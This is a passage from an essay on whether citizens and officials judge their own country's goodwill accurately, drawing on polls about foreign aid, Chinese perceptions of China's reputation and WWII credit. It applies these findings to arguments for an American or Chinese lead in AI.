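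Groups within the same foreign country can also change their views in different directions. Among Nigerian Muslims, the share with a favorable view of the United States fell from 73% in 2025 to 36% in 2026, according to Wike and colleagues, while 82% of Nigerian Christians still had one. Over the same year, confidence in Trump rose 6 points among the Christians and fell 41 points among the Muslims, so an average for Nigeria describes neither group.

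The slower changes follow American elections. The share of Germans who said that the United States considers their country's interests was 19% in 2018, 60% in 2023 and 23% in 2026. Ratings that triple or halve when the presidency changes are mostly ratings of the current government, whether Americans or Germans give them. A national AI lead could last much longer than one presidency, so an argument for an American lead needs a forecast that also covers future presidents.

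## National self-images checked against a record

Comparing how insiders and outsiders see a country's goodwill can't show who is wrong, but researchers can check some other beliefs people hold about their country. An American might estimate what share of the federal budget goes to foreign aid, or how many people in other countries think well of hers. Researchers can compare her answers with the government's accounts or a poll to see how far off she is and in which direction.

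The questions whose answers can be checked against a record are not quite about goodwill. Foreign aid comes closest, because governments spend it largely on people who are not their citizens, even if they also hope to buy influence. A country's reputation is a weaker guide, since foreigners can dislike a kind country. Credit for world history is the weakest, because conquerors have shaped history as much as benefactors have.

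### What Americans think their country gives

In February 2025, the American health policy organization KFF asked 1,322 adults what share of the federal budget goes to foreign aid (KFF, 2025). The average answer was 26%. The true share was about 1%, and only 11% of respondents gave a figure that low.

The Rockefeller Foundation's *An American Perspective on Foreign Aid* (2026) reports similar answers from 2,022 likely voters, who estimated in June 2026 what share of the federal budget went to foreign aid before the Trump administration's 2025 cuts. About 35% thought it was at least a fifth, and 31% thought it was under 5%. The actual share in fiscal year 2024 was 1.04%, or $72 billion out of $6.93 trillion.

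*Budgetary Illusions* (Goldberg and Woodworth, 2026) gathered surveys going back to 1963 and found that Americans typically put aid at 20% to 25% of the budget. College graduates guess lower, at about 10% to 15%, but that is still more than ten times the actual share.

These overestimates make the United States look far more generous than it is, but pride doesn't seem to be the reason, because people who think their government gives a lot mostly object to it. In the KFF poll, 58% said that the country had been spending too much on aid. Goldberg and Woodworth estimate that about 63% of people who put aid at 60% of the budget think it is too much, compared with 36% of those who put it at 1%. Republicans, who like aid less than Democrats do, also gave higher guesses (31% on average, compared with 23%). *We Spend How Much?* (Scotto, Reifler and colleagues, 2017) describes such overestimates as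 a popular explanation for why majorities in rich countries often oppose aid.

An American who resents her country's generosity still believes that it is generous. If she later compares American and Chinese goodwill, she may give the United States credit for money it never spent.

Telling people the true figure changes many opinions about the spending. In the KFF poll, the share saying "too much" fell from 58% to 34%. In 2000, Republicans and Democrats reacted about equally to the figure. But by 2025, according to Goldberg and Woodworth, 62% of the Republicans who had first said "too much" still said so after hearing it, compared with 34% of the Democrats who had. The pollsters asked what people now thought of the spending, so we don't know whether anyone came to think the country less generous.

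### Is the error just about small numbers?

People overestimate most small percentages, including ones that have nothing to do with national pride. In a YouGov survey, Americans guessed on average that 21% of U.S. adults were transgender and 30% were gay or lesbian. The true figures were 0.6% and 3%.

Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, attribute such errors to uncertainty. A person who isn't sure of a number shifts her guess toward the size she would expect such numbers to have. In a simplified version,

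guess = *k* × (true share) + (1 − *k*) × *m*,

where *m* is the share she would expect if she knew nothing in particular, and *k* is how far she trusts her own impression. If *m* is 33% and *k* is a quarter, a true share of 1% becomes a guess of 25%, and a true share of 60% becomes a guess of about 40%. So small things look bigger and large things look smaller.

Americans' beliefs about the federal budget are a good example of a national self-image that can be checked against a record. Goldberg and Woodworth describe a 2013 survey that asked people to divide the whole budget among programs, so their answers had to add up to 100%.

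| Program | Average guess | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Public broadcasting | 3% | 0.1% |
| Foreign aid | 7% | 0.9% |
| Housing assistance | 5% | 1% |
| Medicare | 8% | 14% |
| Defense | 19% | 20% |
| Social Security | 11% | 24% |

Respondents overestimated spending on foreign aid about eightfold and on public broadcasting thirtyfold. National vanity doesn't plausibly explain the broadcasting error, so it's hard to attribute the foreign aid error to it either.

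Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, think uncertainty is only part of the explanation. They argue that people also notice and remember rare things more readily, and so come to believe that those things are common. That might apply to foreign aid, which politicians argue about far more than its cost would suggest. But neither explanation is a theory of self-flattery.

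Another objection is that many Americans take "foreign aid" to include overseas military spending. Williamson reported this in *Public Ignorance or Elitist Jargon?* and wrote for Brookings that the usual statistic is "quite misleading". Military aid to other governments is already part of the 1%, but wars and American bases abroad are not. Defense took about a fifth of the budget in 2013, so anyone who counts a good part of it as aid could reasonably guess 10%. Some of these people may only be using the term loosely. Others may think of the military as something the United States does for foreigners, which is a generous view. Many South Koreans would probably agree with it about the American troops in their country, but many Iraqis would not.

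The usual figure is therefore poor evidence of national bias. *Foreign Aid 2025* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) provides better evidence. It asked Americans whether their country gives more, about the same or less aid than other developed countries, relative to the size of its economy. About 64% said more, including 70% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats. By that measure, the United States gives less than most developed countries and less than the average.

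Respondents didn't have to guess a percentage, so the small-number problem can't explain the result directly. It could still explain it indirectly, because a person who thinks a fifth of the budget goes abroad may doubt that any other country gives as large a share. Some respondents may also have misread the question. The United States gives more in total than any other developed country, according to Voice of the People's *US Spending on Foreign Aid*, so anyone who overlooked the words about the size of the economy would have been right to say "more".

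This finding bears more directly on the impartialist case than the other findings about records, because it concerns both goodwill and a comparison between states. But it compares the United States with countries like Sweden and Japan, and an American who is wrong about that comparison could still be right that her country gives more than China.

Many Americans do notice when their country's record changes. US aid payments fell from $72 billion to $47 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to Citizen Digital's *A year after USAID shutdown, Americans still back foreign development aid*. KFF (2026) reports that in April 2026, 58% of adults knew the administration had cut aid, and 59% said its changes had harmed the health of people in developing countries. Among Republicans, 30% saw harm, 28% saw an improvement and 42% saw no effect.

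### What Chinese people think the world thinks of China

In the most thorough study of a national self-image, *Reckoning with Reality* (2025), the political scientist Haifeng Huang asked Chinese people to guess how foreigners had answered real polls about China and compared the guesses with the results.

In the first survey, in March 2020, as the coronavirus outbreak in Wuhan was becoming a pandemic, Huang asked 2,330 people six questions with six possible answers each. Five were about polls, and one was about the rating IMDb users had given a patriotic Chinese documentary. In one of the polls, 22.6% of Hong Kong residents had a favorable view of the mainland government, but the respondents' median guess was 56.6%. Of the respondents, 97.5% overestimated China's reputation more often than they underestimated it, and 60.9% overestimated it on all six questions.

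A year later, 2,545 new respondents wrote in their own estimates of six poll results. These were on average 34.4 points too high. One of the polls, by Pew, covered 14 rich countries and found that a median of 24% viewed China positively. The others covered Africa, Southeast Asian opinion leaders, worldwide approval of China's leadership, Hong Kong, and support in Taiwan for reunification.

Uncertainty could account for some of this, since several of the true figures were low and a person with no idea might guess 50%. But on the Southeast Asian and Taiwanese questions the median guess was more than 50 points too high, which puts it well above 50%, and people who were merely unsure would have no obvious reason to guess that high. *The Diplomat* (2021) reported a separate survey by the Carter Center and the polling company RIWI in which a vast majority of Chinese respondents thought their country's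 international reputation was favorable, and noted that opinion of China was worsening in much of the world at the time.

Huang then showed about half of the 2,545 respondents, chosen at random, the true result next to each of their guesses. These respondents rated China's current situation, prospects and political system about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale than the other half did. Their expectations of China's success abroad, for instance with its Belt and Road infrastructure program, were 6.4 points lower.

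Two to four weeks later, Huang surveyed the participants again. Guesses by people who had never seen the results were still 34.5 points too high on average, compared with 12.9 points for those who had seen them. The effect on attitudes had barely faded, at 4.9 and 5.9 points. The informed group also gave lower guesses on two new questions, about China's image in Latin America and global confidence in its vaccines, so they had learned something more general than the six numbers they were shown.

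Their views on policy hardly changed. Learning that the world liked China much less than they had thought reduced their support for aggressive diplomacy at first, but it had no effect on whether they thought China should compete with the United States to be the top global power.

Respondents who had overestimated China's reputation on all six questions changed their attitudes after the correction about as much as everyone else. This fits one-sided information better than wishful thinking, because people who wanted to believe in a good reputation should have resisted the correction. Huang also thinks that propaganda and censorship are a large part of the cause.

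A third study, in spring 2025, found a similar pattern among 559 Chinese students at Ohio State University. They still overestimated China's image on all six questions, but they were closer to the truth than the 2021 respondents on the three questions that both surveys asked. Learning the true figures made them less nationalistic and less likely to say that China was on the right track. Students who choose to go to America may have differed from other Chinese people before they left, so their smaller error doesn't prove that living abroad corrects it.

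Chinese people haven't always erred in their country's favor, either. *From "the Moon Is Rounder Abroad" to "Bravo, My Country"* (Huang, 2021) describes how, long after China opened up in the late 1970s, much of Chinese society still admired foreign prosperity and was dissatisfied with conditions at home. Overestimating China's popularity became conspicuous only more recently. A fixed human tendency to think well of one's nation wouldn't produce that change by itself.

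A Chinese citizen who overestimates her country's popularity could still be right about how it treats foreigners. The main harm comes when she thinks most outsiders already agree with her about China's good intentions, because then their disagreement can't prompt her to check whether she is right.

Such a belief can also become more accurate by luck. Favorable views of China rose in many countries between 2023 and 2026, so a Chinese person who has kept the same inflated guess since 2021 may now be closer to the truth.

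Huang expects the error to be greatest in a rising authoritarian state and calls for the same research in other countries. No one has yet done it in the United States, so we can't say whether Americans would be more accurate. In KFF's 2026 poll, though, 64% of Americans said that the changes to foreign aid had hurt how people around the world see their country.

### Credit for history and for winning a war

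In *We Made History* (2018), Franklin Zaromb and colleagues asked 6,185 students in 35 countries to estimate their country's contribution to world history, from 0 to 100%. The averages ran from 11% in Switzerland to 61% in Russia, with American students at 30%. Nobody knows any country's true share, but the shares of all countries can't add up to more than 100%, and the averages for these 35 added up to 1,156%.

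That argument works only if the students were thinking of shares of a single total. The blog post *National narcissism and proportion estimation in surveys* argues that they probably were not, and that the question was vague and did not let students say they didn't know. Singal (2018) reports in *“National narcissism” is rife, finds survey of 35 countries* that national pride accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the estimates.

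People also overestimate the historical importance of invented places. *Why do we overestimate the importance of the country we live in?* (Warren, 2020) describes experiments by Morgan Quinn Ross and colleagues in which participants estimated how much of the history of Oloram, an invented country, was due to one of its territories. Participants who were told there were 50 territories said 12% on average, when 2% would have been the sensible guess. In another experiment, with five territories, people who rated only one gave it 39%, while people who rated all five gave it 20%, which is exactly right. Participants who read more facts about the territory also gave it more credit. Students know many facts about their own country, so they could make this mistake without any pride in it.

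Roediger, Abel and colleagues (2019), in *Competing national memories of World War II*, surveyed 1,338 people in 11 countries, eight of which had fought on the Allied side. Respondents in those eight first said how responsible their own country was for the victory, then divided 100% of the responsibility among all eight and "other countries". The table shows the three largest claims.

| Country | Own people, asked about it alone | Own people, dividing up 100% | People in the other 10 countries |
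|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union (Russian respondents) | 75% | 64% | 20% |
| United States | 54% | 37% | 27% |
| United Kingdom | 51% | 29% | 19% |

The eight countries' claims for themselves came to 309% when people considered only their own country, and to 191% when they had to consider the others. So more than half of the excess disappeared as soon as people thought about everyone else, but unlike in the invented country, a good deal was left. Pride may explain the rest, or it may come from what people learned at school. Germans, Italians and Japanese together claimed 140% of the Axis war effort, with Germans claiming 64% for themselves, which is an odd thing to boast about. (The researchers did ask about "effort" and not about blame.)

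There is no exact record of how much each country contributed to winning the war, but Roediger and colleagues suggest military deaths as a rough measure. The Soviet Union lost about 1.1 million soldiers at Stalingrad alone, more than twice as many as the United States lost in the whole war. Deaths don't capture every contribution, such as the American supplies that helped keep the Soviet army fighting. Still, by this standard the Russians' own estimate of 64% may well be closer to the truth than the 20% that everyone else gave them. People elsewhere may have given a lower figure because they had learned about the war from American films.

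## What is known about officials

A state's leaders and officials would decide how it used a lead in AI, so their view of its goodwill matters more than the public's. They may judge that goodwill more accurately than the public does, because they read intelligence reports and meet foreign officials. But they also want to think well of their own policies, which may make their judgment less accurate.

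Researchers have rarely asked officials how benevolent their own state is and compared the answers with any benchmark. The closest study is about climate talks, and most of its respondents had never been negotiators. Other research on officials is less directly relevant because it measures how threatened they feel or how sure they are of facts.

### Peaceful leaders and frightened neighbors

In a security dilemma, a state that arms only to defend itself can end up less safe, because its alarmed neighbors may arm in response. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of Britain's navy before the First World War. Foreign Secretary Edward Grey told King Edward VII that a German fleet stronger than Britain's would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Germany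 was building its fleet against Britain, but the British often overlooked that their own navy threatened Germany, whether they meant it to or not, because it could seize Germany's colonies and stop its trade.

Two states that both want peace can still end up arming. Suppose that each values the outcome at 4 if neither arms, 3 if it alone arms, 2 if both arm and 1 if only the other does. If *p* is the probability that the other stays unarmed, staying unarmed is the better choice when

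4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above 50%. If being the only unarmed state would mean conquest, worth −7 instead of 1, *p* must be above 90%. A government can therefore sincerely prefer disarmament, think it 85% likely that its rival will stay unarmed, and still arm.

Jervis argued that leaders make this worse when they assume that everyone can see their peaceful intentions. They reason that a rival who objects to their weapons must be planning to attack, because it knows the weapons are only for defense. Jervis found an example in the 1949 Senate hearings on the treaty that created NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson testified that the treaty was aimed only at armed aggression. Senator Tom Connally compared it to a law against burglary, which worries nobody but burglars. Acheson agreed, and said that any nation claiming to be the treaty's target should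 remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth."

Their conclusion follows only if a peaceful Soviet Union would never have objected to the treaty. Suppose an aggressive government would certainly object to an alliance of its rivals, and a peaceful one would object 80% of the time. Someone who thought the Soviet Union equally likely to be either should then raise her estimate that it was aggressive from 50% to only 56% when it objected. Acheson may have understood this. He was asking senators to approve a treaty, and dwelling on how it looked from Moscow wouldn't have helped.

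A leader whose state really is peaceful can still make Jervis's mistake of assuming that foreigners know it is. Her error resembles that of the Chinese respondents who overestimated their country's popularity abroad, and it leads her to underrate her rival's goodwill.

Some leaders do see the problem. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told President Dwight Eisenhower that when one side explained its position, the other suspected it of thinking something else, and that they first had to establish trust. Eisenhower didn't disagree. Jervis reported that by the late 1970s most American decision makers thought the Soviet Union might fear American aggression, and that 36% of military officers considered its motives mainly defensive. Leaders can also be wrong to see a rival as merely frightened. Before the Second World War, British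 leaders tended to think that Hitler wanted only to correct limited grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War.

### How people in climate policy judged their own side

*On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations* (Lange, Löschel and colleagues, 2009) reports on a questionnaire sent in 2004 to about 1,500 people around the world who were involved in climate policy. Of the 230 who replied, about 18% had negotiated at a UN climate conference. The questionnaire listed four rules for sharing the cost of cutting emissions, and respondents said how strongly they expected the European Union, the United States, Russia, and a group of developing countries including China to support each one. The researchers then estimated what each rule would cost each party in 2020 as a share of its economy.

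| Rule | Cost to the EU | Expected strong EU support | Cost to the US | Expected strong US support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs in proportion to emissions | 0.044% | 78% | 0.062% | 41% |
| Costs in proportion to income | 0.056% | 56% | 0.056% | 30% |
| The same percentage cut for everyone | 0.064% | 51% | 0.072% | 61% |
| Equal emissions per person | 0.334% | 40% | 0.687% | 36% |

Respondents expected the EU and Russia each to prefer the rules exactly in order of cost, from cheapest to most expensive. This pattern fits the United States much less well, since respondents expected it to support its cheapest rule least. Lange and colleagues' statistical analysis still linked higher cost to lower expected support from the EU, Russia and the United States, but not from the developing countries.

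These answers describe what other people thought governments wanted. They don't show that officials chose a fairness rule because it cost their own country less, as American and Chinese students seem to have done with the cost of cutting emissions. Some respondents may have assumed that governments support whatever costs them least.

Respondents also judged why each party, including their own, favored the rule that mattered most to it. Among EU respondents, 52% said that material self-interest played an important part in the EU's position, compared with 71% of respondents from the developing countries. Among respondents from the developing countries, 75% said the same about their own side's position, compared with 97% of Europeans. Each group was about 20 points less likely than the other to say this about its own side.

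Europeans rated their own side 45 points less self-interested than the developing countries. Respondents from the developing countries rated their own side 4.5 points more self-interested than the EU. The two groups' combined bias, calculated as for the Israeli and Palestinian ratings, is therefore about 40 points (45 minus 4.5) in favor of their own sides. Most of the bias may have been European, but it's also possible that Europeans saw the difference correctly and the others were too hard on themselves.

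The evidence is weak, as Lange and colleagues acknowledge. When they tried a different statistical model, which they considered less reliable, the effect of judging one's own region was no longer significant. On one question there was hardly any gap, since 88% of Europeans and 89% of respondents from the developing countries thought the public's sense of fairness influenced the EU. Former negotiators were less likely than other respondents to say that pressure from industry had shaped the parties' positions. They may know more about this than outsiders, or may not like to think that lobbyists influenced their work.

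### Power and the feeling of threat

In *The Damocles Delusion* (2025), the political scientist Caleb Pomeroy found evidence that officials of a strong state feel less safe than those of a weak one. Pomeroy asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine leading a country whose neighbor would have a nuclear bomb within six months. All read that there was a 10% chance the neighbor would eventually use the bomb against them. Some read that their own country was much more powerful and had a 90% chance of stopping the program by force. Others read that the two countries were similar in power and that an attack had a 10% chance of success. Participants who imagined leading the more powerful country saw the neighbor as a greater threat, even though the stated risk was the same.

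A second experiment, with 1,434 Americans, added a group who led a weak country. People who led the powerful country agreed more strongly than this group that the neighbor had aggressive intentions, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. They were also much more willing to attack. Pomeroy argues that this is because power leads people to trust their gut feelings and existing beliefs instead of looking closely at others.

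Pomeroy then looked for the same pattern in a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, who included legislators and members of the security services but also journalists, academics and business people. Those who thought Russia had grown stronger under Vladimir Putin were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. This is a correlation, and someone who trusted the Kremlin's account of the world would probably have believed both things. Pomeroy controlled for membership in the ruling party, but that is only a rough measure of such trust.

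The last test used 300 volumes of American foreign policy documents from 1945 to 1988, containing about 142 million words. Many of the documents had been classified. Pomeroy used a computer model that places words close together if they tend to appear near the same words. Words for American strength were closer than words for American weakness to words such as "threat" and "hostile", combined with the names of Cold War enemies. At a National Security Council meeting in March 1970, for example, President Nixon called the United States the strongest nation in the world, while a senior defense official listed the Soviet missiles that worried him. The model can't distinguish an official who was afraid from one who described a threat to get a larger budget.

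None of these tests measures how officials rate their own state's goodwill. A Russian general can feel threatened by NATO without thinking that Russia is kind. The findings matter to the impartialist case because they concern how officials see the rival. If Pomeroy is right, officials of the stronger state are especially likely to underrate the rival's goodwill, and winning a lead could make their view of the rival worse. This would fit Carr's suspicion that power distorts judgment, though he was writing about how the powerful see themselves.

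### Whether expertise helps

Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) collected experiments run on both ordinary people and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. The two groups reacted differently to the treatment in 24% of 162 comparisons, or in 12% after correcting for the number of tests. If that pattern extends to national bias, experiments on the public are a fair guide to officials.

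Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, found that Kertzer's result survived most of their checks but proves less than it seems to. They excluded comparisons that didn't really test a political treatment, which left 139. The treatment clearly affected the public in only 28 of these and the elites in only 30. If neither group reacts to a treatment, their reactions will look alike. The two groups differed in 63% of the cases where the elites clearly reacted. That figure is probably too high, because selecting cases where one group reacted strongly tends to select those where the groups differ.

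Guntermann and Lenz also compared elites and ordinary people who had received no treatment, and found that their answers were very similar, with a correlation of 0.87. So officials probably start from much the same opinions as everyone else. But the experiments covered many political subjects, so they are only indirect evidence about national bias.

In the largest test of officials' judgment, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025), 1,894 military and civilian officials estimated the chance that factual statements about world affairs were true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. The officials came from more than forty NATO allies and partners and were attending colleges such as the US National War College. Statements they rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and when they were completely certain,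 they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys.

The officials also tended to overestimate the probability of whatever statement they were asked about. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to such pairs of questions should add up to 100%, but they added up to 110%. An official who considers only whether an American lead would be good for the world may overestimate the chance that it would be, for the same reason. A simple check would be to also ask whether a Chinese lead would be good for the world, and to make the two answers consistent.

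Overconfidence differs from national bias, since an overconfident official could be too sure that her country is selfish. But it makes any bias she has harder to correct. Friedman found that the officials' errors were easy to reduce. Spending about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been improved some officials' average error score from 0.291 to 0.274, where lower is better. That was still worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

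These were quick answers to a survey, and officials may do better in their real work. Friedman describes a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found them too cautious, and another that found American estimates about nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first but improved over time. Careful procedures and feedback may help where general experience doesn't. But feedback is harder to get on a country's goodwill than on a prediction such as a ceasefire, because an official who believes her country means well may never see evidence she would accept as proving her wrong.

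Research on politicians gives no more reason to trust expertise. In an experiment described in *The Expertise Paradox*, making elected representatives feel like experts increased their self-confidence. Bram ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public in the United States, and found all three groups similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. The tendency was strongest among committed ideologues, politicians in very competitive districts and people who felt most threatened by their opponents. Bram studied party loyalty, so applying the result to foreign policy assumes that politicians treat their country as they treat their party.

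### American and Chinese claims to goodwill

In 1961 the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian, returned from the Soviet Union and reported that the Soviet picture of the United States was strikingly like the American picture of the Soviet Union. Abbe sees a similar pattern today, with the United States and China each accusing the other of expansionism and of exploiting other countries. Each also has an official or semi-official account of its own goodwill.

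In 1996, William Kristol and Robert Kagan published an influential statement of the American account, *Toward a Neo-Reaganite Foreign Policy*, in *Foreign Affairs*. Both had worked in the Reagan administration. They argued that the United States should aim for "benevolent global hegemony", meaning lasting military and political predominance that it would use to spread its principles as well as protect its interests. They also thought most other major powers preferred American predominance to the alternatives.

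Kagan went further in *The Benevolent Empire* (1998), writing that American hegemony was "good for a vast portion of the world's population" and better than any realistic alternative. He thought Americans had learned from the Second World War that their own well-being depended on that of other countries, so even a self-interested American policy would take foreigners into account. His argument is close to the impartialist case for a national AI lead, and it too relies on an insider's judgment.

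The political scientist Samuel Huntington, who had worked in the Carter administration, complained in *The Lonely Superpower* (1999) that American officials praised their country as a benevolent hegemon while lecturing and punishing others. He cited a 1997 Harvard conference where scholars reported that elites in countries with at least two thirds of the world's people, including China, India and Russia, saw the United States as the greatest external threat to their societies. These elites feared for their independence and prosperity more than they feared an American invasion.

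Huntington's figure counts the entire populations of countries whose elites distrusted the United States, not just the people who did, and it rests on scholars' impressions rather than a survey. Elites in Beijing or Moscow also had their own reasons to resent American power, such as US support for dissidents. Still, Kristol and Kagan's claim that other powers preferred American hegemony drew mainly on Japan and the European allies, so both sides may have accurately described the countries they mentioned.

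The Chinese account relies on history. In 2014 Xi Jinping said that the Chinese people have no gene for invasion in their blood, and in 2021 he said that China had never bullied, oppressed or subjugated the people of any other country. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston tested the idea of a peaceful tradition in *Cultural Realism* (1995) against ancient Chinese military texts and the Ming dynasty's strategy toward the Mongols. He found that Ming officials generally preferred to attack when they were strong enough. In *Harmony and War* (2011), Yuan-kang Wang reached a similar conclusion about the Song and Ming dynasties.

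David Kang defends part of the claim in *East Asia Before the West* (2010). He counts only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841, far fewer than European states fought in those centuries. His count leaves out the steppe peoples, including the Dzungars of Central Asia, whom the Qing dynasty destroyed in the 1750s. So the record refutes the claim that China never subjugated anyone, but is compatible with the weaker claim that China was often restrained toward neighbors who accepted its supremacy. More recently, China invaded Vietnam in 1979 but has not fought a full-scale war since, while the United States has fought several.

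In *China's Use of Military Force* (2003), Andrew Scobell suggested how Chinese leaders could sincerely believe that their country is peaceful. He argued that they think of their tradition as purely defensive and can describe almost any use of force as defense, including a first strike. Someone who classifies wars this way can't find a counterexample to that belief. Americans can do the same by describing their wars as liberation.

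These statements don't show what the speakers believed. A leader who thinks her country is benevolent and one who only wants foreigners to think so would give the same speech. Kristol and Kagan were out of office when they wrote, so they had less reason to be diplomatic, but they were trying to win support for larger defense budgets. Officials' private papers are better evidence. Pomeroy searched American documents for the language of threat, and a search for what officials told one another about their country's goodwill would test the bias more directly. A similar search would be harder in China, which has restricted access to most of its foreign ministry archive since the early 2010s.

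## How arguments for an American or a Chinese AI lead treat the question of goodwill

In April 2025 Tomás B. asked, in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, whether anybody had published a reason to think that outsiders would fare well under a national AI lead. The reasons given in the post's 87 comments and in the best-known arguments for such a lead fall into four kinds. Some people claim that the leading state, or its population, wishes foreigners well. Some trust its institutions to keep it from abusing its power. Others argue that the rival would be worse, or that the rival's developers would be more likely to lose control of AI.

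### Promises to outsiders

Advocates of an American lead usually propose that the United States share the benefits of AI with countries that cooperate. They rarely claim outright that its government cares about foreigners. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s program through which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology. He hoped that even the adversaries would eventually prefer the deal to competing.

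Amodei's aims in that essay are impartial. He wrote of the dignity and equality "that we owe to every human being on earth", and described a "dream scenario" in which the economies of developing countries grow by 20% a year. But he thought this would take a huge effort in global health, philanthropy and political advocacy, and did not predict that a leading government would bring it about unprompted.

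Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed a similar bargain in *Situational Awareness* (2024), his essay on the race to superintelligence. The US government makes no impartial argument. In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House described a race for "global dominance" and promised a golden age for the American people. It offered American AI to countries willing to join an American alliance, partly to keep them from buying from rivals.

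China published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* three days later. In it, the Chinese government wrote that AI could be an international public good and promised to help poorer countries use it. The plan did not call for a Chinese lead. The government had set that goal in a 2017 plan to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, which it justified by economic growth and national security.

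| Text | Offer to other countries | What they must do in return |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essays | A share of AI's benefits, chips and joint defense | Support the coalition and reject AI-powered repression |
| *Situational Awareness* | Peaceful benefits, and a promise not to attack them with superintelligence | Give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules |
| *America's AI Action Plan* | American chips, models and software | Join America's AI alliance |
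| *Global AI Governance Action Plan* | Help with infrastructure, training and open-source AI | Nothing stated |

A conditional offer is weak evidence of goodwill, because a government with none (*w* = 0 in the formula for benevolence) would make the same offer if it wanted allies or customers. A better test is how it would treat a country that refused, or one too poor to have anything worth trading. In a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the coalition should make the disadvantages of staying outside clear. If a dictator refused to join, his subjects would suffer some of those disadvantages for a choice they didn't make. Amodei might reply that ending dictatorship justifies this. That argument is impartial, but it needs an estimate of how many dictators would give in.

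Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that the coalition would be a closed group of states, though Amodei wants it to admit less democratic countries that meet its standards, and ideally the entire world. The Chinese plan has no entry conditions, but it doesn't commit China to any amount of help, so a government that wanted only influence could have written it.

Some commenters did claim goodwill directly. Robo, an American relying on a limited number of conversations, wrote that Americans think about how to provide public goods to the rest of the world, while people in China were usually confused about what policy a country could have other than putting itself first. JenniferRM pointed out that Americans give to charity and created Wikipedia, which the Chinese government blocks. Afterimage, a non-American, replied that this compared ordinary Americans with China's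 leaders, and that it wasn't clear to a non-American that President Trump cared more about the world's citizens than the Chinese Communist Party did.

A third commenter argued that the United States had mostly let other countries go their own way even when it had extreme military dominance. One example is its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. This is better evidence than charity or Wikipedia because it shows how the government behaved when it had a lead. But the United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and faced a huge Soviet army, so it may have held back as much from weakness as from goodwill.

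### The rival's record

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described two possible futures in the *Washington Post* in July 2024. In one, the United States and its allies would build AI that spread its benefits widely. In the other, authoritarian governments would keep the benefits to themselves, spy on their own citizens and build cyberweapons to use against others. "There is no third option," he wrote. Altman gave reasons to fear the second future, but he assumed without argument that the United States and its allies would share the benefits in the first.

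Aschenbrenner admitted that he didn't know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, then cited its record, including the tens of millions of deaths under Mao, the mass detention of Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei ranked the actors most likely to use AI to seize power. He put the Party first because it combines strong AI with autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state. He put democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of other autocracies and AI companies such as his own.

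Amodei wrote that he was not singling out China "out of animus", and that Chinese people were the most likely victims of their government's AI. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats his view of China as nationalism, on the grounds that he sees an existential threat and not a country of people with ordinary desires and fears. This overlooks his distinction between the Party and the population. But his sincerity doesn't show that he is unbiased, because people can rarely detect their own biases by looking inward.

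Most of this evidence concerns people who live under the Party's rule, so it is only indirect evidence of how China would treat a Kenyan or Brazilian. Anthropic gives more direct evidence in *2028* (2026), a paper arguing for a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic writes that the Party hacks governments and corporations around the world, and that its exports of surveillance technology have helped foreign autocrats stifle dissent. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories whose access to chips it wants to restrict, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion too.

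Anthropic also imagines a Chinese laboratory being the first to match Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's own model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. The Party could then have used the Chinese model to break into American infrastructure. Chinese people have reason to fear the same from the United States. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared the release of Mythos to an enemy mounting an automatic Gatling gun while China was still sharpening its swords. A Kenyan might be alarmed if either government had such a tool first.

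Amodei's newest essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (end of November 2026), gives three reasons not to pause AI development: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. It takes the first as a premise. Amodei had written a little more about that reason in September, when he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He argued that projects associated with the Party would take risks with AI that American companies were carefully preventing, and that China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily.

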